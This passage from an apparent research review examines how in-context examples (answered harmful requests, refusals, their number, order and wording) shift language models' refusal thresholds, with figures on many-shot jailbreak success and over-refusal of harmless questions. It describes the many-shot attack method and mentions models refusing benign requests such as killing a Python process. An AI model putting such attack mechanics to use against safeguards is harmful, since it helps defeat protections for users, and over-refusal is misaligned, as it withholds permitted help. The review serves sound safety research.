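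*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) came closer to conversation than studies of one-word labels by using complete exchanges as the history. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes or no to questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements. Those judgements were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The history changed the model's usual verdict in 15.3% of comparisons overall and in about 11% of those on forum comments. The standardised effect was half as large in GPT-5.2 as in the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. Five turns had as much effect as fifty, and in two small models the position of the lopsided turns made no difference.

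Temkit shows clearly that earlier turns affect later judgements, but its results are poor evidence for its conclusion that a conversation pulls verdicts towards the prevailing answer. Its bias score measures the change in the probability of the answer that dominated the history. After mostly-"no" histories the score was −0.113, which by that definition means that "no" became less likely. On the code questions, two models also gave "yes" a higher first-token probability after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories.

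Findings on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode are almost immune to position bias, which is pronounced in models below 32 billion parameters. But that paper studies the position of material in a prompt generally, and its findings may not extend to the order of examples. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), adding examples made order matter more on reasoning tasks, for both a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model, while order continued to have little effect on classification. Two small models that DeepSeek had trained on a reasoning model's output were among the most order-sensitive in Li and colleagues' tests. The biases seem weaker in large recent models, at least for classification, but it would be premature to assume that reasoning removes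 them from decisions about refusing.

### What the view predicts for refusals

If examples work mainly through counts and position, a prompt containing only refusals should shift the model's threshold, increasing over-refusal with little change in d′. Wei and colleagues measured falls in attack success that fit this prediction but don't test it, because those results come only from harmful requests.

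If the model tends to copy the latest kind of reply, the last example should matter most. In a prompt that contains both refused and answered requests, moving a refusal to the end should make the model refuse more of everything, and a safety example should work better just before the user's request than at the start. Wei and colleagues' theory predicts no such effect. But copying can't explain the order effects that Dai and Patel found, because every request in their examples had been answered.

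If this view is right, unrelated examples should also work as well as relevant ones. A cookery assistant's refusal to recommend shares should protect against a request for bomb-making instructions about as well as a refusal to explain bomb-making would. This is the least secure of the view's predictions, because unrelated inputs lowered performance in Min and colleagues' experiments, and the attention heads that Yu and Ananiadou studied gave more weight to similar examples. A weaker version, in which unrelated refusals have some effect but relevant ones have more, fits these findings better.

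A stricter test would keep the number and order of refusals the same but swap the requests, so that the assistant refuses the harmless ones and answers the harmful ones. If the model only copies the pattern of refusals, this should not change what it refuses next. Krishna Kumar's results with swapped labels suggest that it would, although they don't show that the model would learn the reversed rule.

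## The case that examples are evidence the model weighs

Krishna Kumar's results with swapped labels suggest that the pairing of request and reply matters. A third view, which could explain why, is that the model uses the examples as evidence about which character is speaking or which task is under way, and continues the text accordingly. On this view, answered harmful requests make a permissive assistant more likely, and refusals make a cautious one more likely. The refusal boundary can then move in either direction, and how far it moves depends on the strength of the evidence and on how likely each kind of assistant was to begin with.

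This fits one account of how developers make chat assistants. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a proposal called the persona selection model, in which a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Presumably, a prompt can still elicit the others.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives some support to the idea that models treat examples as evidence. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote about looking at the stars in the style of a pirate captain, a noir detective and a drill sergeant. The researchers then measured how improbable each text was under the same model without the role-play instruction. The text was improbable at first but became less so as it went on, approaching the level measured with the instruction in the prompt. One would expect this if each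 word counted as evidence for the role and against the Assistant, although the paper calls that interpretation speculative.

### Prior odds and accumulating evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into a formula. It compares the hypothesis that the model is in a certain character with the hypothesis that it isn't. The odds are the first probability divided by the second, and after N examples that all fit the character, their natural logarithm is

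log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log odds, before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the returns from extra examples diminish. The probability of behaving in character is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). Bigelow and colleagues call this probability the model's belief, but it describes only the model's output.

If every example added the same amount of evidence, α would be 0, as in Wei and colleagues' theory. Bigelow and colleagues let later examples add less evidence because earlier work, including the power law for many-shot attacks, had found diminishing returns.

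Suppose the prior log odds are −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that the evidence is the square root of N.

| Examples | Evidence | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 98% |

The first 16 examples raise the probability by 12 points, the next 48 raise it by 76, and after that it levels off. The sharp rise comes from converting log odds into a probability, since the evidence itself grows more and more slowly. A developer who tested this model with 4 and then 16 examples could easily conclude that examples hardly affect it.

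The formula also gives the number of examples at which the two hypotheses are equally likely:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the worked example, overcoming the model's initial resistance takes 6², or 36, examples. With prior log odds of −12 it would take 144, so doubling the resistance quadruples the number of examples needed.

The derivation also covers mixed examples, where the evidence depends on the number of examples that fit the character minus the number that don't, divided by N^α. Adding 12 opposing examples to the 36 in the worked case would give (36 − 12)/√48, or about 3.5, and the probability would fall from 50% to 7%. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this, because all the examples in their experiments pointed the same way.

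### The persona test

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of 1,000 questions, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would say a certain statement. The prompt included up to 128 earlier questions, answered as a character with that trait or belief would answer them. Half of the fitting answers in each set were "yes" and half were "no", so a model that repeated one label would have matched the character about half the time. Llama started well below half and ended close to 100%, which majority-label bias can't explain.

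They also used activation steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) by adding a multiple of a fixed vector that points towards the character. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, as if the prior had changed. They fitted the formula to some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. The correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged 0.98, and was 0.97 or 0.98 for three other models. One of these, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, adopted the characters after only a few examples.

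This is good evidence that examples and steering add up in log odds, but weaker evidence for the growth law. The held-out data came from other steering strengths, not from longer prompts, and many smooth S-shaped curves would correlate highly with results like these. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sequences of examples, so any effect of their order largely cancels out. Finally, the results measure "yes" answers to questions about character, which is a different behavior from writing or declining to write a harmful reply.

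In another test, they gave Llama sentences of financial news with the sentiment labels systematically swapped. The formula still predicted its behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.96, but the model needed far more examples to adopt the new labels than to adopt a character. Krishna Kumar gave the same model only eight swapped examples and got near-chance accuracy. On the evidence view, the usual meaning of "positive" gives the normal labels a strong prior, and eight examples may be enough to weaken it but not to establish the reverse.

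### How deeply safety training reaches

If examples work as evidence, training could make a model safer in two ways. It could make harmful behaviour less likely at the start, or it could damage the model's ability to produce that behaviour at all. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to distinguish these with a formula for the probability of the next example after n examples of a behaviour:

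p = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

The behaviour has prior probability ρ₁ and the alternative has ρ₂. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of an example of the behaviour under the behaviour and the alternative, respectively, and K is how much the model learns from one example. The result is a weighted average of P₁ and P₂. As the number of examples, n, grows, it approaches P₁, provided P₁ is larger than P₂ and ρ₁ isn't zero.

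Training that lowers only the prior ρ₁ therefore delays the behaviour without preventing it. With P₁ = 0.8, P₂ = 0.2 and K = 1, each example multiplies the odds by four, so three or four more examples would undo a hundredfold cut in the prior odds. Lowering P₁ would reduce the level the curve eventually reaches.

Arora and colleagues first trained small models on text from five artificial generators, then trained them further on one of the five. A little supervised fine-tuning greatly changed the models' priors over the generators but mostly preserved what they had learned about the other four. DPO, by contrast, changed what they had learned about all five, including the favoured one.

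They then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on persona questions and harmful requests from HarmBench. The tuned version started with a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. They concluded that tuning only changes the prior.

Arora and colleagues' own fitted values don't quite support "merely". On the harmful requests, P₁, the level at which the curve flattens out, fell from 0.85 in the base model to 0.39 in the tuned one. On the persona questions, P₁ rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1, while K fell by more than half. The 0.39 is also hard to interpret, because they measured the probability of one fixed compliant opening, not of a whole harmful reply, and a tuned model might comply just as fully with different wording.

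The formula also fits harmful requests much worse than persona questions. For the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the typical error was about 2% of the average probability on persona questions and 19% on harmful requests. For the 405-billion-parameter version, these errors were about 1% and 35%. Three other formulas, none based on a theory of belief, did about as well overall. In the artificial setting, the Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but a simple power law was slightly better when given the first 10%. Arora and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it. Safety training seems to leave much of the unwanted behaviour recoverable, but the evidence doesn't seem to show that it changes only the prior.

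### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

A rival account holds that reading examples in a prompt affects a model's computation in a similar way to fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which measures the model's error on some examples and adjusts its weights to reduce that error. Examples in a prompt leave the weights unchanged, and their effect ends with the prompt. On this account, a series of answered harmful requests would resemble a brief course of harmful training.

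The idea comes mostly from work on simple mathematical problems. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites evidence that transformers, the networks behind language models, learn to carry out gradient descent in a single pass when trained on random linear-regression problems. Another study showed how one transformer could train a smaller one inside itself, but *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) notes that real models show no sign of this.

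Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, applied the account to refusals. They put 1 to 16 answered harmful requests before a fixed harmful request and recorded the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They plotted these states on two axes, chosen beforehand to capture the most variation across a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the states lay among those for harmful prompts. They moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 they lay among those for harmless prompts. Both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed this drift.

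This observation suggests that the examples change how the model represents the request, not just the first word of its reply. It doesn't show that the drift causes the compliance, and a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the internal state. Testing equally long runs of harmless examples would show how much of the drift comes from prompt length alone.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that the examples act as fine-tuning. Let Z be the internal state for the request, θ the weights, L the error on an example and η the size of the training step. They write the state after N examples as

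Z(θ − (η/N) Σ∇L) ≈ Z(θ) − (η/N) ∇Z · Σ∇L

The left side is the internal state after a small training step on the examples. The right side is a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, and it correctly describes what such a step would do. But the left side already assumes that reading the examples is equivalent to taking a training step, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

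The formula doesn't predict the growing drift either. It divides by N, so it averages the examples' effects instead of adding them. Sixteen examples that all push equally hard in the same direction would move the state as far as one. For the drift to grow, η would have to increase with the number of examples, and nothing in the derivation makes it do so.

The drift fits the evidence view equally well. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of experiment as Bigelow and colleagues but estimates the model's belief from its internal state instead of its yes-or-no answers. Each character has its own direction in the space of internal states, and a stronger belief corresponds to a state further along that direction. Movement towards the harmless region could therefore reflect a belief that strengthens as evidence accumulates.

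### Why order is a problem

Both accounts have trouble explaining why the order of the examples matters. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) shows that the problem extends beyond Wei and colleagues' theory, because any ideal updater that treats the examples as independent once the character is known makes the same prediction whatever their order.

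Falck and colleagues derived a second check. If a model generates some further examples itself and then makes its prediction, the prediction shouldn't change on average, because the model has received no new information. In simple artificial tasks, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes failed this check, with predictions that held steady over short runs but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

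Gradient descent on the average error ignores order too, and *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) uses this as an argument against the fine-tuning account. Order would matter if each example produced its own training step, in sequence, and part of Chen and colleagues' derivation has this form. But their final formula is a plain sum, which ignores order, even though their own defence works far better at the end of the prompt than at the start.

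The order effects are too large to ignore. The largest that Dai and Patel measured, 35 points, is a change of at least 1.46 in log odds. In the worked example above, increasing the number of examples from about 28 to about 45 would have the same effect.

### Amendments that could absorb order effects

The simplest amendment to the Bayesian account is to let older evidence count for less. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating matched the models' predictions only roughly. The fit was much better, and in some cases almost perfect, when each new flip slightly reduced the weight of all the earlier ones.

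Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same with dice and numbers drawn from a bell curve. All six models discounted older evidence, and the instruction-tuned versions did so more than the base versions. Here too, the source changed halfway through, so some discounting was sensible. A source that never changed would better test whether models discount older evidence when they shouldn't.

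Even mild forgetting produces a strong recency effect. Suppose the model starts at even odds, each new example shifts the log odds by one unit, and older evidence loses 10% of its weight with each new example. Five refusals followed by five compliant answers give an 84% probability of compliance, while the reverse order gives 16%.

Forgetting could also explain why order matters when every example shows compliance, as in Dai and Patel's experiment. Answering a harmful request is strong evidence of a permissive assistant, while answering a harmless one is hardly evidence. A model that weighs examples as evidence but forgets earlier ones should therefore comply more when the harmful examples come last. If the model only copied the last reply, order should make no difference, since that reply complies either way.

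Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) defend the evidence view differently in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that single predictions depend on the order of the examples, but argue that a model can still be close to an ideal updater on average. They show that the expected error of one random order equals the error of the average prediction over all orders plus the extra error from using only one. After 256 binary observations, like coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were within 0.020 bits of the ideal, and closer to it than to a simple count of past results. They traced the order effects to the part of the network that encodes each word's position.

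That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a deployer much. Even an average error as small as 0.020 bits would allow one order to give a probability of 42% and another 58% when the right answer is 50%. A deployed prompt uses only one order. Averaging would mean running several orders for each request and combining the results, which takes more compute and, for written replies, is not straightforward.

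One can also drop the assumption that the examples are independent. Shuffling the turns of a conversation loses information, unlike shuffling the patients in a drug trial. If an assistant refuses three requests and then gives in to three, its next reply should probably differ from that of an assistant that complies three times and then becomes strict. On this reading, some sensitivity to order is correct. It would still be unwelcome in a safety policy, where the deployer intends the examples as an unordered set but has to list them in some order.

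All these amendments risk making the theory fit any result. Wang and colleagues use belief updating to explain why examples of refusals should strengthen a prompt that gives the model a safe role. To explain why the same examples weaken a prompt that describes a task, they switch to attention, arguing that longer examples leave a smaller share of it for the instruction. But the role prompt is also an instruction at the start, so the examples should dilute it just as much. Forgetting is easier to test because it adds only one number per model. Researchers could estimate that number from some orderings of a set of examples and check whether it predicts the model's refusals under the other orderings.

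## Does the content of the examples matter, or only their number and order?

Dai and Patel built their study around prompts in which the assistant answers every request. Their harmful examples paired a harmful request with a helpful answer, and their harmless examples paired an ordinary request with one. Both kinds should have the same effect if models copy the most common kind of reply, as the copying view holds, but the harmful ones should count for more if models weigh examples as evidence.

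The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B up to 128 examples, followed by one of 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks. They ran each request twice, with different randomly drawn examples. They used WildGuard to judge refusals. It counts a reply that redirects the user as a refusal, but counts answers with warnings, and poor answers that show no sign of refusing, as compliance.

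### Testing the copying view

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses. Under the total-count hypothesis, a testable form of majority-label copying, only the number of answered requests matters, whatever they are about. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the harmful examples matter, because the model already answers harmless requests, so more examples of this have no effect. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter, and harmless examples can make the model either more likely to comply with a harmful request (amplification) or less likely (dilution).

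One experiment tested the total-count hypothesis by keeping the number of examples fixed and raising the harmful share from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points. If the hypothesis were right, the compliance rate would stay flat. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, it generally rose with the harmful share, and a chi-squared test, which checks whether rates differ by more than chance, rejected the hypothesis at all six totals from 4 to 128 examples.

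GPT-OSS rarely complied, whatever the prompt contained. The test rejected the total-count hypothesis at four of the six totals when the harmless examples came from general chat, at two when they came from OR-Bench, and at none when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish harmful from harmless examples, but for GPT-OSS this depends on where the harmless examples come from. That isn't evidence for copying either, because GPT-OSS barely reacts to examples, so its results can't tell us much about how they work.

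For the other three models, neither the phrasing nor an alarming topic seems to explain the effect of the harmful examples. The pattern held with the rewrites, which kept the sentence structure but changed the topic, so that instructions for building a bomb became instructions for building a PC. It also held with the alarming but harmless requests from OR-Bench, except in OLMo with only four of those requests as examples.

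Copying alone therefore doesn't explain the results in three of the models, although it could still be part of the explanation. Dai and Patel didn't pair harmful requests with safe answers, so the effect could come from the harmful requests, the harmful answers or the combination.

### What the harmless examples do

They next kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted the results with a logistic regression:

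logit P = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

P is the probability of complying with a harmful request, and its logit is the log odds. N_h is the number of harmful examples, and N_b is the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is zero, harmless examples make no difference, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. If β₂ is positive, harmless examples make compliance more likely (amplification), and if it is negative, they make it less likely (dilution).

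With natural logarithms, raising the number of harmless examples from 0 to 31 multiplies the odds of compliance by 32^β₂. The last column of the table gives this factor.

| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Change in odds from 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.01 | × 0.96 |
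| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | × 1.12 |

In Gemma, 31 harmless examples would cut a 50% compliance rate to about 33%. Most of the effect comes early, since the first seven reduce the odds of compliance by a third. OLMo's coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-OSS shows a tiny amplification, where the same 31 examples would raise a 10% compliance rate to about 11%.

Recency bias can't explain the dilution, because Dai and Patel put the harmless examples at the start of the conversation, where it would give them the least influence, and the harmful ones just before the test request.

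The harmless examples probably pushed Llama towards refusal. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, its compliance was 10.5 points lower than with an empty history. Extra examples of any kind might weaken the effect of the harmful ones, and the formula from Bigelow and colleagues could produce this because it divides the evidence by a power of the total number of examples. But this weakening could at most return compliance to its level without any examples.

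Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant, which also refuses harmful requests. A permissive assistant would answer ordinary questions too, so the evidence view can explain this only if the requests also count as evidence. A long conversation about everyday matters is more typical of an ordinary assistant than of one that people use for crime. Wei and colleagues' theory counts only the replies as evidence, which rules out this explanation.

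*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports a similar trend in newer models that read both text and images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Attack success rose steadily with the share of harmful examples. The paper describes the harmless examples as counter-evidence. The trend alone doesn't establish that they act this way, because a larger harmful share also means more harmful examples when the total is fixed.

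By contrast, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that harmless examples in very long prompts raised attack success as much as harmful ones did, most clearly in Llama models. Their prompts also carried an adversarial instruction, and they tested only 50 requests, so this is weaker evidence about what examples do on their own. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that harmless examples always protect a model.

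### When the harmless examples stop mattering

The saved versions of OLMo show that the effect of harmless examples can change during training. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.09, so 31 harmless examples raised the odds of answering a harmful request by more than a third. After preference optimisation (DPO), β₂ was −0.01. It stayed there after reinforcement learning, which did lower compliance overall.

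The early version partly behaved as the copying view predicts. Examples of the assistant helping with ordinary requests made the model more likely to help with harmful ones, though harmful examples also had an effect of their own. Dai and Patel read this as a sign that the model's safety was not separate from its general cooperativeness until preference optimisation separated them.

That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model. Each stage also used its own training data, so the content of the preference pairs may have contributed as much to the change as the method did. The result also doesn't explain why the finished Llama and Gemma models show dilution when none of the OLMo versions did. Dai and Patel couldn't repeat the comparison on those models because most developers don't release versions from the intermediate stages.

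### Copying the form without complying

Models do copy the examples, but in some models this affects the form of a reply much more than the decision to help. Dai and Patel began every example reply with a fixed phrase, either neutral or agreeable, and checked whether the model used the phrase in its own reply. They used 64 examples, half of them harmful.

Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with the neutral phrase when the examples used it. When the examples used the agreeable phrase, Llama began 51.5% of its refusals with it, even though the phrase sounds willing. Gemma used the agreeable phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals, so the format of the examples had no visible influence on how it worded its refusals.

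Llama's copying also barely varied with how often it complied. When only a quarter of the examples were harmful, it complied less often than with no examples, but it still used the neutral phrase in around nine out of ten replies. A developer who sees a model adopt the style of refusal examples therefore learns little about whether it has adopted their safety line.

The phrase could also change whether a model complied, and the direction of the effect varied by model. Compared with examples that had the same requests and kind of reply but no fixed opening, the agreeable phrase raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma and made no difference in GPT-OSS. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may make Gemma more cautious or interfere with the format it normally uses when it complies.

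The wording of refusals matters too, at least in base models. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) compares two example refusals of the same request, one from URIAL and one written by GPT-4. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were safer with the URIAL version. The paper's explanation, which is only a guess, is that the URIAL refusal says plainly that the assistant can't help before making suggestions.

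Harmful text may also have little effect unless the prompt presents it as behaviour to continue. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. They measured how often it gave misaligned answers, such as advice to cut off a lonely person's social support, rather than how often it failed to refuse. The rate stayed below 1% when the reckless answers appeared as documents to consult, and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same answers appeared as examples of the assistant's replies.

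Liu and colleagues then tested the harmful content and the instruction to continue it separately. Harmful text with an instruction to carry on in the same manner produced 54.3% misaligned answers for both topics. Safe text of the same length with the same instruction produced none, and harmful text without the instruction produced at most 1.4%. So in this model, the content had a large effect, but only when combined with the instruction. The gap for finance was widest with two to eight examples and narrowed with more, as Gemini began to refuse. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect.

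### Refusals and answers in one prompt

Dai and Patel never put a refusal in the prompt, so their results don't show what a model does when earlier replies conflict. Chen and colleagues included only one refusal among 32 answered harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on two benchmarks.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% |
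| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| End | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The large drop in the last row may not be a recency effect, because the "end" position comes after the test request. The model reads the test request, then a different harmful request and its refusal, and then replies. The refusal may work here by interrupting the exchange, so that the model no longer responds directly to the test request. Comparing the start and middle positions is fairer because the refusal comes before the test request in both. Moving the refusal from the start to the middle lowered attack success by a further 15.5 points on HarmBench and 17.8 on AdvBench.

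One refusal among 33 examples, placed in the middle of the prompt, lowered attack success on HarmBench by 21 points, although a simple count of labels would give it very little influence. When Chen and colleagues ran Wei and colleagues' in-context defence with ten refusals, attack success fell by only 8.5 points. The two defences used different examples, and Chen and colleagues had chosen theirs with care, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of number from that of quality. It does make it unlikely that the number of refusals matters most.

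A model's own refusal can also affect what it does next. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models respond to the same smaller requests in a new conversation and after a larger request. On requests from public benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with the smaller request 16 points less often after refusing the larger one, and Gemini 3 Flash 28 points less often. A model that copies its last reply would be expected to behave this way. However, the comparison includes only conversations in which the model refused the larger request, and these may be about the subjects it was most reluctant to discuss.

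Claude Opus 5 fits the copying account less well. Asking for something larger first lowered its compliance by 13.3 points on the benchmark requests but raised it by 36.5 points on requests for only a verdict. A general habit of repeating refusals would not produce changes in opposite directions, so the content of the second request must also matter.

Wang and colleagues added either three answered harmless requests or three refused harmful ones to a written safety prompt, but never mixed the two kinds in one prompt. If models mostly copied the kind of reply they were shown, the refusals should have made them clearly safer than the answers did. On average across four datasets, answers and refusals had almost the same effect. With the task prompt, the share of safe replies fell by 3.0 points with answers and 4.0 with refusals, and with the role prompt the two averages were only 0.3 points apart.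 The standard deviations ranged from 3.1 to 7.6 points, which is too large to conclude much from any of these averages.

Models differed more than the averages show. On AdvBench with the task prompt, three harmless answers lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety by 9.7 points, while three refusals left it almost unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, the harmless answers raised safety by 4.7 points and the refusals lowered it by 10.7, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were copying the examples.

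None of these experiments fully separates the effect of the kind of reply from the effect of the request it answers. To do that, researchers would need to use equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers, and independently vary which requests the assistant refuses and whether a refusal or a compliant answer comes last.

### How much the order adds

Dai and Patel measured the effect of order more cleanly for prompts in which the assistant always complies. They arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in five ways. Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most when the harmful examples came last, less when the two kinds alternated or appeared in random order, and least when the harmful examples came first or sat between two blocks of harmless ones. The gap between putting the harmful examples last and putting them first was about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, while GPT-OSS's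 compliance barely changed.

The harmful examples had almost the same effect in the middle as at the start, even though they were 16 examples closer to the test request in the middle. Fairly fast forgetting would explain this. If evidence loses 10% of its weight with each new example, it keeps 19% after 16 more examples and 3% after 32, so the harmful examples would have little influence in either position.

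Order still had a large effect on Gemma's compliance when only 16 of the 64 examples were harmful. Gemma complied with 51.1% of the test requests when the harmful examples came last, and with 22% to 32% in the other orders. Without any examples, it complied with 22.4%.

But forgetting isn't the whole explanation. If later examples simply counted for more, putting the harmful ones last would always produce the most compliance and putting them first the least. Two results break this rule:

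- With 16 harmful examples, Llama complied 19.7% of the time when they came first and 15.8% when the order was random.
- With 48 harmful examples, Gemma complied 72.5% of the time when the two kinds alternated for as long as the harmless ones lasted, and 68.3% when all the harmful ones came last.

These gaps of about four points are small compared with the main effect, but larger than chance differences between replies would normally produce. Dai and Patel suggest that scattering a few harmful examples among harmless ones makes the harmful ones less effective in Llama. In Gemma, however, some alternation made the harmful examples more effective.

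The relative effects of content and order also differ between these two models. Among 64 examples, increasing the harmful ones from 16 to 48 raised Llama's compliance by 27.5 points, while changing only the order of an even mix raised it by 19. For Gemma, the same increase in harmful examples, with the harmful ones last, raised compliance by 17 points, about half as much as changing the order could. Content and order both matter, but a developer who generalized from Llama would underestimate how much order matters for Gemma.

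## Do examples move only the line they were meant to move?

Most studies of in-context examples, including Dai and Patel's, measure only how often models answer harmful requests. This measure misses two possible side effects. Examples of refusals may make a model refuse harmless requests too, and examples of bad behaviour on one subject may change its answers on others.

Examples need to affect some requests beyond the ones they show. Wei and colleagues' in-context defence wouldn't work if each example refusal affected only near-copies of the refused request. The difficulty for a deployer is getting examples to affect the right requests and no others.

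### The refusing sentence and the reasons

A typical refusal has two parts: a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the effect of each part in a prompt. They added two refusals to the URIAL prompt, which then had two ordinary requests with helpful answers and three refused requests, about taking revenge on a bully, torturing a friend and manipulating someone. The versions of the prompt differed only in whether the refusals contained the stock sentence, the explanation, or both.

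They ran these prompts on three base models. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful instructions. The harmless look-alikes came from XSTest and a similar set called OKTest. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered.

| Model | Refusal examples contain | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
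|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stock sentence | 6% | 1% | 58% | 65% |
| | Reasons | 6% | 6% | 81% | 84% |
| | Both | 4% | 3% | 52% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock sentence | 0% | 1% | 52% | 53% |
| | Reasons | 0% | 4% | 72% | 68% |
| | Both | 0% | 4% | 49% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Stock sentence | 0% | 1% | 58% | 55% |
| | Reasons | 2% | 7% | 81% | 71% |
| | Both | 1% | 3% | 63% | 58% |

The models answered 20 to 23 percentage points more of XSTest's harmless questions when the examples contained only reasons than when they contained only the stock sentence. For instance, one model explained how to kill a Python process when the examples contained only reasons, but refused when they contained the stock sentence, with or without reasons.

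It is harder to tell whether the models also got better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. The next table gives d′ (discrimination) and c (the threshold, lower when the model refuses more readily), calculated from the MaliciousInstruct and XSTest columns.

| Model | Stock sentence | Reasons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | d′ 2.53, c −1.06 | d′ 2.43, c −0.34 | d′ 1.93, c −0.92 |
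| Mistral-7B | d′ 2.38, c −1.14 | d′ 2.33, c −0.58 | d′ 1.73, c −0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | d′ 2.53, c −1.06 | d′ 2.35, c −0.30 | d′ 2.21, c −0.77 |

Replacing the stock sentence with reasons changed c a lot and d′ very little, so on these figures the threshold shifted. Removing the stock sentence from a full refusal raised d′ in all three models, by 0.1 to 0.6. That suggests better discrimination, but with only 100 harmful requests, the sampling error on each difference is around 0.3 to 0.4.

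Llama does better on AdvBench. It answered 6% of those harmful requests whether the examples used the stock sentence or the reasons. Because it answered more harmless questions without answering more harmful requests, d′ rises from 1.76 to 2.43.

Kim and Kim's judging method may also hide some of the benefit. Their judge counted a reply to a harmful request as compliance even if it offered only vague alternatives, and a model that gives reasons without saying no may well produce such replies. They later had GPT-5.1 judge models they had trained on the same kinds of refusal. For the models trained on reasons alone, compliance on MaliciousInstruct fell from 6% to 2% for Llama and from 6% to zero for Mistral. Reasons without the stock sentence probably improve discrimination, but by less than the XSTest column alone suggests.

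The experiment doesn't show how much over-refusal the refusal examples cause, because every prompt contained three of them. Even with reasons alone, the models refused or evaded 19% to 28% of XSTest's harmless questions. URIAL's instructions, which tell the model to avoid harmful content, could cause part of that. Chat models may also respond differently, since they already refuse some requests without examples.

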